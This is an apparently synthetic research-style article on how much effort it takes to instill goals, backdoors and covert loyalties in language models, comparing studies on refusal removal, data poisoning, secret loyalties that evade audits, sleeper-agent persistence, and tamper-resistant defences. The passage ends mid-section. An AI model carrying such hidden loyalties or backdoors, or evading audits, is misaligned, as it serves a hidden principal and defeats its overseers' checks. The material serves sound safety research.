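# Measuring the effort required to instill a goal in a language model

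## What does it mean to instill a goal, and to call it cheap?

Instilling a goal in a language model means training it to pursue some outcome across varied situations, including ones absent from the training data. The outcome can be benign, such as keeping users' medical details private, or harmful, such as quietly advancing one politician's career. In this literature, a model has a goal if it steers toward the same outcome in many different conversations, whether or not anything inside it resembles wanting. Researchers still disagree about how to test for this pattern of behaviour.

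Since about 2022, companies, academic groups and policy analysts have reported that changing a model's behaviour takes very little effort. They measure that effort in training examples, hours on a graphics processor (GPU), dollars or share of the training data, and the changes they describe are often quite different.

### How training changes a model

A language model uses numbers, called weights or parameters, to compute what text is likely to come next. Pretraining sets these numbers from scratch. The developer feeds in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the weights step by step so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, far smaller than commercial models, on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens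 of more selected material. Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100s, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, does not follow instructions.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, and developers use it to turn a base model into an assistant. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, human writers supplied roughly 13,000 demonstrations. Developers now often use millions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reported that people preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Even the larger modern datasets are small compared with pretraining data. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned on 2.15 million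 conversations, about 4 billion tokens, which is on the order of 1% of the text the model had already been trained on.

A LoRA adapter makes fine-tuning cheaper still. It is a small set of added weights, and training changes only these while the original weights stay fixed. Its strength is adjustable, too. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, blend a fine-tuned model with its original according to

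W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_tuned,

where q runs from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the full effect of training). With an adapter this amounts to turning one scaling number up or down. An instilled behaviour therefore comes in degrees, and a report that the training "worked" is incomplete without the degree.

Two kinds of fine-tuning data matter most for goals, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) used both. Demonstration training, which the paper calls transcript distillation, fine-tunes the model on conversations in which the assistant shows the target behaviour. *AuditBench* used 3,000 such conversations per behaviour, plus 3,000 ordinary ones to keep the model otherwise normal. Synthetic document training fine-tunes the model on generated texts that describe it as having the behaviour. *AuditBench* used 40,000 of these documents per behaviour, all about fictional evaluations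 of a fictional model. Both methods worked for all fourteen behaviours tried, on the same 70-billion-parameter model. The number of examples used to instill the same behaviour was therefore 6,000 or 40,000, depending on the kind of data, and fewer might have been enough with either method.

### Removing refusals, adding a trigger response, instilling a goal

Arguments about cheapness often run together results on three operations that have little in common beyond the use of training.

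Chat models decline certain requests because their developers fine-tuned them to. Undoing this is a form of tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal activations to weaken its safeguards, and it takes very little effort for anyone who has the weights. *Badllama 3* (2024) reported removing the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 models in minutes of GPU time and for cents. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) described a fine-tuning run for the same purpose, on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, that took about ten minutes on one GPU, not counting the "non-trivial effort" of preparing good training data. Those results are on older models, but a 2026 paper makes a similar claim in its title, *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*. Safeguards can also weaken by accident. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) treats well-meaning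 users as a separate threat, because they can damage a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

Adding a fixed response to a fixed trigger is a different task. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The study pretrained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on data that included poisoned documents, which are inserted to produce an unwanted behaviour. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest models, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. The backdoor counted as successful if perplexity, a measure of how improbable a stretch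 of text is, rose by more than 50 after the trigger, and it rose by more than 200.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, instilled something closer to a goal, a secret loyalty, which is a disposition to covertly advance a particular person's interests. Their models encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only with users who already hold extreme views of the relevant kind, and otherwise behave as ordinary assistants. The model has to recognise the situation without a fixed trigger phrase, and its reply has no prescribed wording. Training used 60,237 conversations, after which the behaviour appeared in about 70% of the new test conversations where it was supposed to.

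Their paper is especially useful because it includes a control. On the 7-billion-parameter model, with the same LoRA set-up, they also trained an ordinary backdoor, in which one phrase triggers one sentence. The backdoor worked 100% of the time by 896 training samples. Taken at face value, these results mean that the loyalty needed about 67 times as much data and still worked less often.

The exact ratio is only a rough guide. At around 1,024 samples the backdoor also fired on 21% of inputs that lacked the trigger, and this rate fell to 1% only by 16,000 samples. If the backdoor counts as finished at that point, the gap shrinks to less than four to one. Many of the 60,237 conversations also serve to teach the model when to hold back. Still, the loyalty clearly seems to need more data than the backdoor, and since the training method was the same, Lamerton and Roger attribute the difference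 to the complexity of the behaviour. The loyalty they studied is also narrow. They draw a spectrum from fixed-trigger backdoors through narrow secret loyalties to full ones, ordered by how wide a range of circumstances activates the behaviour. When an automated auditor that knew exactly what to look for held its own conversations with the three main models, the loyalty appeared in only 40 to 50% of them. So 60,000 conversations produced something short of a goal that the model pursues flexibly.

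Removing a model's refusals takes little effort and adds no new ability, so it does not show that instilling a goal is easy. The model already learned to answer the forbidden question in pretraining, and refusal is a shallow habit that developers add late. Training a trigger response does add something, but only a single association, which a tester can check by typing the trigger. To pursue a goal, the model must recognise an open-ended range of situations, choose an act that suits each, and leave everything else alone. Producing gibberish on cue is not evidence that it can do any of this.

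Because models generalise, a little narrow training can change their behaviour broadly. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026), a forum post, cites the finding that a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code became broadly misaligned on unrelated tasks. But whoever runs that training gets whatever disposition follows from the data, which is not the same as choosing an outcome and a beneficiary. Sheshadri and colleagues provide stronger evidence that instilling a goal can take little effort, because their fourteen behaviours include a secret geopolitical loyalty and 3,000 demonstrations sufficed. However, they measured success differently from Lamerton and Roger, by having another model grade responses in fifty scenarios designed to draw the behaviour out, and it is hard to say how much of the twentyfold difference in data comes from that. The effort required to instill a goal has to be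 measured on goals, and it might turn out to be low.

### Who calls it cheap, and what they infer

The most common inference is that misuse is now feasible for small actors. Anthropic, whose staff took part in the poisoning experiments, called 250 documents "trivial" to create compared with millions, and concluded that the vulnerability is far more accessible to attackers than people had assumed. It also cautioned that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, which earlier work had already found harder to produce. It added that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting any particular document into a developer's training data, rather than the number of documents needed.

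Citations of the 250-document result sometimes omit its limits. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report with recommendations for the US government, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models "of any size", although the experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters. They also cite it as evidence that bigger models are easier to backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that the required number of documents stays about constant as models grow, so bigger models are easier targets only in the sense that the poison is a smaller share of their data. Banerjee and Aarne do carefully make the distinction that matters here, separating systematic political bias, basic backdoors and sophisticated secret loyalties. They say it is unclear whether poisoned pretraining data could produce a sophisticated loyalty at all.

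A more hopeful inference is that good values also take little effort to instill. In 2022 OpenAI said that InstructGPT's extra training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and took this as a sign that such training mostly "unlocks" abilities the model already had. *Alignment is proven tractable* goes further and argues that developers can now load human values into a language model to a meaningful extent, which nobody could do a decade ago. It also warns against concluding that the rest is easy, and adds that if values are trivially erased, nobody really loaded them. That condition applies equally to harmful goals.

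A change in a model's behavior may take little effort in one direction and more in the other. In an experiment by Tice and colleagues, the benign change took much less effort. They added synthetic documents about AI systems to pretraining, about 1% of the text in each case. Documents about well-behaved systems cut the rate at which the base model picked the misaligned option from 45% to 9%. The same share of documents about badly behaved systems raised it only to 51%, and had no effect on questions for which the researchers had generated no matching documents.

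Safety researchers benefit when instilling a goal takes little effort, because they can then more easily build model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a known undesirable property so that they can study it. Sheshadri and colleagues released 56 of them. Wang and colleagues doubt that the usual measurements are complete. They reviewed eleven earlier studies and found that all reported how often the target behaviour appeared, four also reported the model's general knowledge, and none fully measured the quality of its ordinary conversation. One released set of models, trained to follow a hidden decision rule, kept 85.7% of the original model's score on a conversation benchmark and 46.7% on a measure of how natural its written reasoning looked. It may be easy to instill a behaviour but hard to do so without damaging the model in other ways, and most published figures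 cover only the first task.

### What a complete claim contains

All of these disputes come from treating cheapness as a property of a number. It is better to state it as a relation:

(E, M, A) → (S, D)

The result of instilling a goal can be stated in this form: effort E, spent on model M with access A, produced behaviour level S and left detectability D. E covers data, computation, money and people's time. M is the particular model, including its size and earlier training. A is the access available to the person instilling the goal, from public web text to the full weights. S covers how often the behaviour appears where it was intended and how reliably it stays absent elsewhere (selectivity). D is how likely a specified audit is to find the behaviour afterwards.

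A claim that gives only E is incomplete, because the same E can mean different things. Using the 250 documents takes little effort for someone who can place text in another organisation's training data, since that organisation pays for the pretraining. A researcher repeating the result from scratch would have to pay for the pretraining too. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the same technique may produce either a basic backdoor or a sophisticated loyalty, depending on whether the model is capable enough to plan on someone's behalf. They judged that the models of the time were not, and expected this to change soon. If they are right, the same effort will produce more sophisticated loyalties as models improve, even if the methods don't. Detectability can also vary when the behaviour is the same, as Sheshadri and colleagues found when models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit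 than models trained on demonstrations.

Lamerton and Roger give a nearly complete set of values. E was 60,237 conversations, and M was the open Qwen-2.5-Instruct models at 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. A was control of the weights and training data. S was an activation rate of 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% at the three sizes, and the loyalty was absent in at least 97.5% of the near-miss conversations. D depended on what the auditor knew. An auditor who did not know whom the model served found nothing with a fixed set of prompts, while one who knew exposed the loyalty in 10 to 17% of attempts by asking direct questions. E is the least complete entry because a count of conversations leaves out the work of designing and generating them.

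## Why can published cost figures not be compared?

Most studies report less information than Lamerton and Roger do, and their figures come from experiments with different models, training settings and tests of success. Researchers working on image classifiers had the same problem earlier and measured how badly it distorted their results.

### Image classifiers

In data poisoning, someone alters training pictures so that the finished classifier mislabels a picture of their choice. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) re-created four competing methods, each as its inventors had tested it, and found success rates of 92%, 88%, 86% and 69%. These rates can't be used to rank the methods because the tests used different neural networks and different numbers of poisoned pictures. The attack with 92% success used 50, the one with 88% used five, and the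 other two used 500 and 800. One of the original papers had also compared its attack with an earlier one, even though the two had different limits on how much a poisoned picture could differ from the original.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then changed one setting at a time. People who train image classifiers routinely flip and crop the training pictures at random, which is called data augmentation, but the two top-scoring attacks had never been tested with it. With augmentation, one fell from 92% to 51% and the other from 88% to 19%, so two attacks that had looked about equal were now 32 points apart. Switching to a more widely used network cut the weakest attack from 69% to as little as 18%. Each figure is an average over 100 trials, so luck is unlikely to explain the drops.

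They also rejected the field's standard measure of effort, the poison fraction. When the same percentage of the data was poisoned, an attack's success still depended strongly on the size of the dataset, and different groups could use different sizes. Limiting the attacker to 1% of the data therefore doesn't determine how many pictures are poisoned or how likely the attack is to succeed. They proposed a benchmark with set scenarios, modern networks and a tight limit on visible changes to the pictures.

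*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to defences. Researchers had usually tested new backdoor methods against a few older ones on a few models, partly because the field moved fast and partly because other people's methods were hard to reproduce. *BackdoorBench* tests 20 attacks and 32 defences under one protocol, with five poison fractions, four networks and four datasets, for a total of 11,492 attack-defence evaluations. It still reports the amount of poison as a fraction of the training data, but this is less of a problem when the datasets are fixed, because anyone can convert the fraction into a number of images.

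Wu and colleagues left out methods that had too many settings to tune or whose results varied too much between identical runs. That rule is sensible for a benchmark, but it excludes the methods for which failed attempts probably add most to the cost.

### Two benchmarks for language models

Language models now have benchmarks of this kind too, mostly for tampering, because the removal of refusals has been studied most. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) checked which of six common tests of harmfulness and usefulness the papers behind four well-known defences had used. Only one test, a general-knowledge exam named MMLU, appeared in more than one paper.

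Hossain and colleagues test 21 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and five have a built-in defence. They run nine attacks on each model. For each pair of model and attack, an automated search tries 40 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights, for a total of 7,560 trials. From each search, they keep the trial with the highest score on StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how fully a model answers harmful requests. They exclude trials in which the model lost more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

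A study that doesn't cap how much capability a model may lose could report that little effort was needed when it had really broken the model. When the search could ignore the cap, one 8-billion-parameter model fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. It looked very harmful by its StrongREJECT score, but it had lost most of the ability that would make it useful to a criminal.

All 21 models reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with the wording tricks people use to get around refusals, was the strongest attack on 14 of them. Its mean score was 0.84, only slightly above the 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning of all the weights. Fine-tuning a LoRA adapter, which trains far fewer weights, scored almost as high, at 0.81.

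Other results depended on the model family. After tampering, instruction-trained Qwen3 models were slightly less harmful than their base versions, while instruction-trained Llama 3 models were slightly more harmful than theirs. No single correction factor would therefore convert one family's figures into the other's.

The clearest evidence that effort matters comes from a side experiment in which Hossain and colleagues weakened the LoRA attack to at most 64 training steps, with only 2% harmful data, and then tuned the defences against it. On Qwen3-8B, a defence called Booster cut the attacked model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, neither Booster nor the other defence they tuned kept any model below 0.82. Readers therefore need to know how much effort the attacker made to judge whether Booster works.

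*TamperBench*, though, searches for the most damaging result. It shows how far a determined attacker can get with 40 tries, but it doesn't measure how little effort would have been enough. Counting only the most damaging trial would also leave out the effort spent on the other 39.

Even two benchmarks built for comparability can disagree. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps each under several attacks and tested them every 100 steps. At each test they multiplied a safety score by a capability score:

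score(t) = safety(t) · capability(t)

They then combined the scores over the whole attack. A Llama 3 model protected by TAR, a defence that trains a model against simulated tampering, came last. Hossain and colleagues instead conclude that TAR helped somewhat, because the protected model's worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than that of the same Llama model without a defence.

Hossain and colleagues also found that TAR had badly damaged the model before any attack. Its MMLU-Pro score was about 0.18, compared with about 0.45 without the defence. But their 10% cap compares each attacked model with itself just before the attack, so it doesn't count the damage done by the defence, whereas Dahlgren and Muhamed's multiplication does. The two benchmarks also define safety differently, one by how fully a model answers harmful requests and the other by how many questions about hazardous biology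 it gets wrong.

### Examples and steps

In each training step, the training program processes a batch of examples and then adjusts the weights once. The number of examples a model has seen, counting repeats, is therefore the number of steps times the batch size, a conversion that often causes confusion.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that papers proposing a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning. When other researchers test such defences, even the best withstand only several hundred steps. Others often repeat this observation. Hossain and colleagues cite it as a contrast between thousands of steps and several hundred steps, but the original compares examples with steps.

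The size of the gap between the claims and the outside tests depends on whether training is counted in examples or steps. Training on 10,000 examples takes 1,250 steps with a batch size of 8 but about 156 with a batch size of 64, which is fewer than the several hundred that outside testers found. Some of the apparent overclaiming could therefore come from the difference in units, but not all of it, because the TAR team originally claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps, the same unit the outside tests used.

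Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, computation and effort as competing measures of an attack and note that no existing framework settles which to use. They also doubt that a large number of steps is much of an obstacle. Several thousand steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so resistance that looks strong when measured in steps may add very little to the cost of an attack. Obtaining the training data might be harder, but they say this is unclear.

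### Running the same attack again

Even if two studies used the same model, unit and test, their figures could differ because training involves chance. A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the training examples.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested how much this matters for TAR and for RepNoise, a defence that scrambles a model's internal representations of harmful material. The RepNoise team had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues reproduced this result using the released model and the original code, data and settings, with the examples in their original fixed order. Then they shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three original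 learning rates, the most successful of the five runs left the defended model about as harmful as an ordinary Llama 2 chat model after the same attack.

TAR also failed under some seeds. Other small changes could drastically alter the results for the two defences, such as using a different implementation of the training program with the same attack settings, or a slightly different prompt format in the final test. A reader of the original papers would have greatly overestimated the effort needed to break these models, which for RepNoise meant trying the same attack a few more times.

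*Representation Noising* (RepNoise, 2024) had partly disclosed the problem in an appendix. At one learning rate, its defence held for three passes through the data with one seed but failed within one pass with another. Because the method was so sensitive, the team reported all its main results from one standard seed and gave no averages.

The TAR team published its findings in an updated version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). A widely used data-loading program had been replacing the researchers' chosen seeds with a default one. The team had also found harmful material in data that was supposed to be harmless, and retrained its models. It confirmed that resistance at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the data, but in nearly all its attacks, resistance held steady for 500 steps regardless of the order.

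The size of that corrected figure depends on whether effort is counted in steps or examples. In the TAR attacks that Qi and colleagues list, the batch size is 32 or 64, so 500 steps amount to 16,000 or 32,000 examples. The same result therefore supports both "resists tens of thousands of examples" and "resists only several hundred steps".

The choice of random seed can still change which defence looks better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with another defence, BECON, by how harmful a model is after an attack (lower is better). In one attack setting, RepNoise did better with the first seed, scoring 15.74 to BECON's 27.47. With two more seeds, RepNoise scored 44.35 and 36.91 while BECON stayed near 25, so BECON had the better average over all three, 25.55 to 32.33. In a second setting, RepNoise again did better only with the first seed, but by enough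 to make the two averages almost equal.

Chance affects cost in a way that is easy to write down. If one run costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, the expected spending up to the first success is

expected cost = c / p

plus the cost of testing each result. A defence that stops four runs in five multiplies the attacker's bill by five, which is worth something but is a long way from making the attack impossible. A study with a single seed measures c well and tells us almost nothing about p. Depending on which seed it used, it will report either that the attack costs c or that it doesn't work at all.

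Attacks can also fail to carry over from one model to another. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that also repeats earlier experiments, tried to reproduce BadAgent, a method of planting backdoors in models that carry out tasks with software tools. The original experiments used small adapters on models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. On models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, adapters did not plant the backdoor effectively, and the survey team had to train all the weights. A smaller model can therefore need more extensive training than a larger one. Full training also did not produce quite the same behaviour, because in the larger of these models the backdoor tended to appear without its trigger.

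### What nine studies report

The table below lists the effort reported by nine studies from 2023 to 2026. The oldest is now only of historical interest. *Language Model Unalignment* (Bhardwaj and Poria, 2023) reports removing most of the refusals from the ChatGPT of the time with 100 examples, for less than $2, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The model then complied with 88% of harmful test questions, up from under 3%. Small datasets have continued to work since then. In 2026, Hossain and colleagues used 64 harmful examples on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.93.

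Four of the other studies concern backdoors. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) automates the whole process, and *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) covers models that produce both text and images. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) covers how to choose the most effective poisoned examples, and *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) covers attacks that exploit developers' wish to score well on benchmarks. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tests defences against tampering as the harmful training continues.

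"NR" (not reported) means that a study gives no figure in its description of costs and training set-up, though one may appear elsewhere in the paper. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the number of steps, the batch size and, for tokens, the maximum length of an example.

| Study | Examples | Tokens | Steps | GPU-hours or FLOP | Money | Access | People's time | Failed runs | Detectability |
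|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj and Poria, on ChatGPT | 100 | NR | NR (3 passes) | NR | under $2 | fine-tuning service | "a matter of days" | NR | NR |
| Qi and colleagues, on TAR | 32,000 or 64,000* | NR | 1,000 | NR | NR | full weights | NR | 5 runs per attack | NR |
| *AutoBackdoor* | 100 | NR for training | NR | 0.12 GPU-hours | about $0.32 | weights | NR | NR | NR |
| Hossain and colleagues | 64 (largest models) | NR | NR | NR | NR | full weights | NR | best of 40 trials kept | NR |
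| Dahlgren and Muhamed | 4,000* | at most 8.2 million* | 500 | NR | NR | full weights | NR | NR | NR |
| *A Few Steps Further* | 9,000 | answers only | 3,375 | omitted, with reasons | NR | weights | NR | 96 runs; earlier sweeps excluded | NR |
| *Token by Token, Compromised* | NR | NR | NR | 8 or 3.5 GPU-hours | NR | black-box or white-box | NR | inside about 1,000 hours of development | NR |
| *Pick Your Poison* | NR | NR | NR | 76 GPU-hours per search | $75–150 | training data | NR | unreported runs roughly doubled the total | NR |
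| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | NR | NR | NR (2 passes) | about 2 hours on A100s | NR | NR | NR | no automated search | NR |

None of the nine rows shows how easily the change to the model could be detected. This hardly matters for the four studies of tampering with open weights, because someone who strips the refusals from a private copy has no auditor to get past, but it matters a great deal for a backdoor, which is meant to stay hidden. A paper may well test defences in another section, but the reader then has to work out whether the model tested is the one whose cost is reported. Research on hidden goals does better, since audits are central to both *AuditBench* and the work of Lamerton and Roger.

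The column for people's time is almost as empty, with one entry. Bhardwaj and Poria say that they reached their result within days of OpenAI opening its fine-tuning service, whereas reaching a 70% success rate by prompting alone had taken nearly a year. These are calendar times, which don't show how many people worked or for how long. Seven of the nine rows also lack a count of training tokens, and six lack a price.

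The filled cells are not much easier to compare. The column for failed runs contains six different kinds of entry, none of which is a failure rate. In the column for computation, even correct figures measure different things. The figure for *Token by Token, Compromised* covers only training, on one A100 GPU. The figure for *Pick Your Poison* covers a search for good poisoned examples, which took about 1,500 short training-and-test runs of three minutes each on a newer GPU, the H200. The same paper reports about 40 minutes per run in its full-sized setting, where a search with as many runs would take about 1,000 GPU-hours.

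Even a single row can be ambiguous. *AutoBackdoor* reports that its complete process takes about 21 minutes on a single A100, but also that it uses 0.12 GPU-hours, or about seven minutes. Perhaps the GPU sat idle while another model generated the data. The $0.30 computing cost works out to $2.50 an hour for seven minutes or $0.86 an hour for 21. Converting that cost to another GPU or another year's prices therefore requires guessing which duration the team paid for.

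*A Few Steps Further* handles this better than most by not giving a total. Its recorded training times leave out much of the work of generating answers, judging them and building the defences, so their sum would have been too low. The omitted work was large. The team saved 2,016 versions of its models and had each one answer 1,000 harmful prompts, which meant generating about two million answers. In such an experiment, checking whether the training worked may take more work than the training.

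In the table, Bhardwaj and Poria give a price of $2 in 2023 for removing ChatGPT's refusals with 100 examples, and *AutoBackdoor* gives $0.32 in 2025 for planting a backdoor with the same number. Too much information is missing to conclude from these prices that changing a model's behaviour has become six times cheaper, or that planting a backdoor now costs less than removing refusals once did. Without token counts, nobody can tell whether the two sets of examples held similar amounts of text. Without GPU-hours for ChatGPT, nobody can separate the computing from OpenAI's pricing, while the $0.32 is mostly the rent of one GPU for a much smaller job on an open model with 8 billion parameters. Neither paper reports people's time or failed attempts. The *AutoBackdoor* price includes generating the examples, but the $2 doesn't. Bhardwaj and Poria took their 100 examples from a set of 1,960 that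 they built over several rounds of generating answers, discarding the unsuitable ones and retraining another model, and they did not record what this cost.

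## When does a goal count as instilled?

The cost of instilling a goal also depends on how reliably the model must follow it. Bhardwaj and Poria spent $2 to get a model that complied with 88% of harmful test questions. Reaching 99% might have taken several times as many examples, or been impossible with any number.

Because an instilled behaviour comes in degrees, its cost has no definite value until someone fixes a success threshold, the level at which a study declares the goal instilled. If r(E) is the rate at which the behaviour appears after effort E, the cost of reaching level S is

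C(S) = min { E : r(E) ≥ S }

or, in words, the least effort at which the rate reaches S. Plotting r against E gives a cost curve, and a reader can use it to look up the cost for any threshold. A study that reports only its final result gives one point on the curve.

The choice of threshold can reverse the ranking of two methods. These invented figures show how often a goal appears after training by each method:

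| Training examples | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 35% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 68% | 31% |
| 4,000 | 80% | 74% |
| 8,000 | 89% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 95% | 99% |

Method A needs 1,000 examples to reach a threshold of 50% and method B needs 4,000, but at a threshold of 95%, A needs 16,000 and B needs 8,000. Two teams with different thresholds could therefore each honestly report that their own method needed fewer examples. If method A had levelled off at 90%, the number of examples it needed to reach 95% would be undefined, because no amount of training would get it there.

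### What a study can test

A threshold of 70% is hard to interpret unless the study defines what the percentage measures. The obvious choice is how often the model shows the behaviour in cases it has not seen. Lamerton and Roger, who trained a secret loyalty to one politician into models of three sizes, took care to make their test conversations differ from the training data. They used Grok-4 to write the test conversations and two other language models to write the training data. They also gave the simulated users in the test characteristics, writing styles and ways of escalating that the training data lacked.

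The loyalty appeared in 140 of 200 test conversations for the smallest model, 139 for the middle one and 140 for the largest. With a threshold of 70%, two models would pass and the third would fail by one conversation. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 63% to 76%, so the test can't distinguish the three models. It would be more sensible to apply the threshold to the bottom of the interval.

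Another language model graded each conversation turn by turn and counted the whole conversation if a single turn showed the loyalty, so longer conversations gave the loyalty more chances to appear. Lamerton and Roger checked 50 of the grader's decisions by hand and agreed with 45. In the other five, the grader had marked the loyalty as present where they did not, so the true rates are probably a little lower than the published ones.

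"Unseen" tests can vary in how closely they resemble the training data. In an earlier forum post, Lamerton and Roger reported rates of 85 to 93% on new samples from the same source as the training data. They did not state whether these were the final versions of the models, so the drop to 70% may not come entirely from the harder test. Scores fell much further on a less familiar test of three more models, which they trained on the same kind of loyalty data diluted with ordinary conversations. These models scored between 55.5% and 64.5% on the Grok-4 test. They were then tested in conversations with Petri, an automated auditing program from Anthropic that was given the politician's identity and the conditions that should bring the loyalty out. Petri elicited the loyalty in none of 20 conversations with the first model, three of 20 with the second and none of 20 with the third. With a threshold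 of 50%, all three models would count as having the loyalty on the Grok-4 test, but none would on the Petri test.

In the Petri test, the smallest model showed loyal-looking behaviour in 40% of conversations after loyalty training but in 70% before it, apparently because the original model would help an extremist with almost anything. A raw rate therefore can't show that training instilled a goal unless the untrained model takes the same test, and the threshold should apply to the difference between the two rates. The main results don't include this comparison for the Grok-4 conversations. Even so, a general willingness to help extremists probably doesn't explain the 70% in those conversations, because the trained models refused nearly all requests of the same kind on behalf of other politicians.

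#### Selectivity

Those refusals are what selectivity measures. Lamerton and Roger define two versions of it:

activation selectivity = 1 − (rate of the behaviour when the user lacks the relevant extreme views)

principal selectivity = 1 − (rate of the behaviour when the user supports a different politician)

The principal is the person whose interests the model serves. Across the three sizes, activation selectivity was 97.5 to 98.5% and principal selectivity was 99 to 100%.

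Much of the training data went into achieving this. About 65% of the 60,237 conversations showed the loyalty in action, and the rest, roughly 21,000, showed the model refusing in similar-looking situations. To find out what those refusals contributed, Lamerton and Roger trained another 7-billion-parameter model without them. Its activation rate was 77%, higher than the main model's 69.5%, although the intervals overlap. Activation selectivity fell to 78% and principal selectivity to 81%. Someone who measured only how often the loyalty appeared would therefore conclude that a third of the data was useless or even harmful.

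A selectivity requirement can also change the measured effort for a single run. The fixed-trigger backdoor, for example, needed 896 samples if only its activation counted, but 16,000 if false alarms also had to fall to 1%, about 18 times as many.

There may be a trade-off between the two qualities. Petri found the loyalty most often in the model without refusal examples, in 70% of conversations compared with 50% for the main model of that size. Lamerton and Roger suggest that the refusal examples may weaken the loyalty in unfamiliar situations. They also consider two other explanations for its weakness there, that the models were too small to generalise and that the synthetic training data was not good enough.

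#### New means to the same end

A harder test is whether the model pursues the outcome by means absent from its training, since someone who wants a politician to succeed can help in many ways. Lamerton and Roger's models learned to encourage users to take extreme action. The test might ask them to summarise the news or compare two policy proposals, and check whether their answers favour the politician.

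They describe the behaviours in their experiments as pre-defined, so in none of them does the model freely choose how to pursue the politician's interests. People worry most about loyalty in which the model does choose. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* concentrates on models that would pursue someone's interests continuously, using their own judgement of the context, with no outside trigger. The 60,237 conversations don't show how many it would take to instill that kind of loyalty. That number might be enough for a more capable model, or even a hundred times as many might be too few.

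#### Survival

Models usually go through more than one round of training, so a study can also require that the behaviour survives the next round. In the best-known work on this, *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models with backdoors that triggered unsafe behaviour, then gave them safety training. As Lamerton and Roger summarise it, the backdoors persisted. Adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them, could hide a backdoor without removing it. Larger models kept their backdoors more reliably.

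Later results are more mixed. The gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted during pretraining weakened under continued training on clean data. Refusing harmful requests is an instilled behaviour too, and *A Few Steps Further* found that it eroded under harmful fine-tuning even in models with special protection.

These findings are consistent because the later training differed. Safety training that never includes the trigger does little to change the model's response to it, whereas fine-tuning on answers to harmful questions directly trains the model not to refuse, thousands of times over. "Survives further training" is therefore incomplete in the same way as "cheap". A usable requirement would be that the rate stays above S after a stated number of steps on a stated kind of data. Lamerton and Roger did not train their loyal models further, so their results don't show whether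 a routine round of safety training would remove the loyalty.

#### Retained capability

The model should also remain useful, since a broken model can't pursue anything. Lamerton and Roger measured the change in ordinary conversation with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token:

KL = average over positions of Σ P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) )

P is the original model, Q is the trained one, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the two models make identical predictions. It was below 0.006 for all the main models on real conversations between users and ChatGPT.

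That is a very small change, but a low value is expected because the training penalised exactly this quantity on conversations from the same collection. It also doesn't rule out damage elsewhere, such as in mathematics or long tasks. The penalty protected the diluted models less well, with divergences of 0.020 to 0.024. Scores on an independent test of ability before and after training would be more convincing.

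### How much harder was the loyalty than the backdoor?

Lamerton and Roger's comparison with a fixed-trigger backdoor is the best available evidence that a goal-like behaviour takes more effort to instill than a trigger response. It also shows how the lack of an effort curve affects a conclusion.

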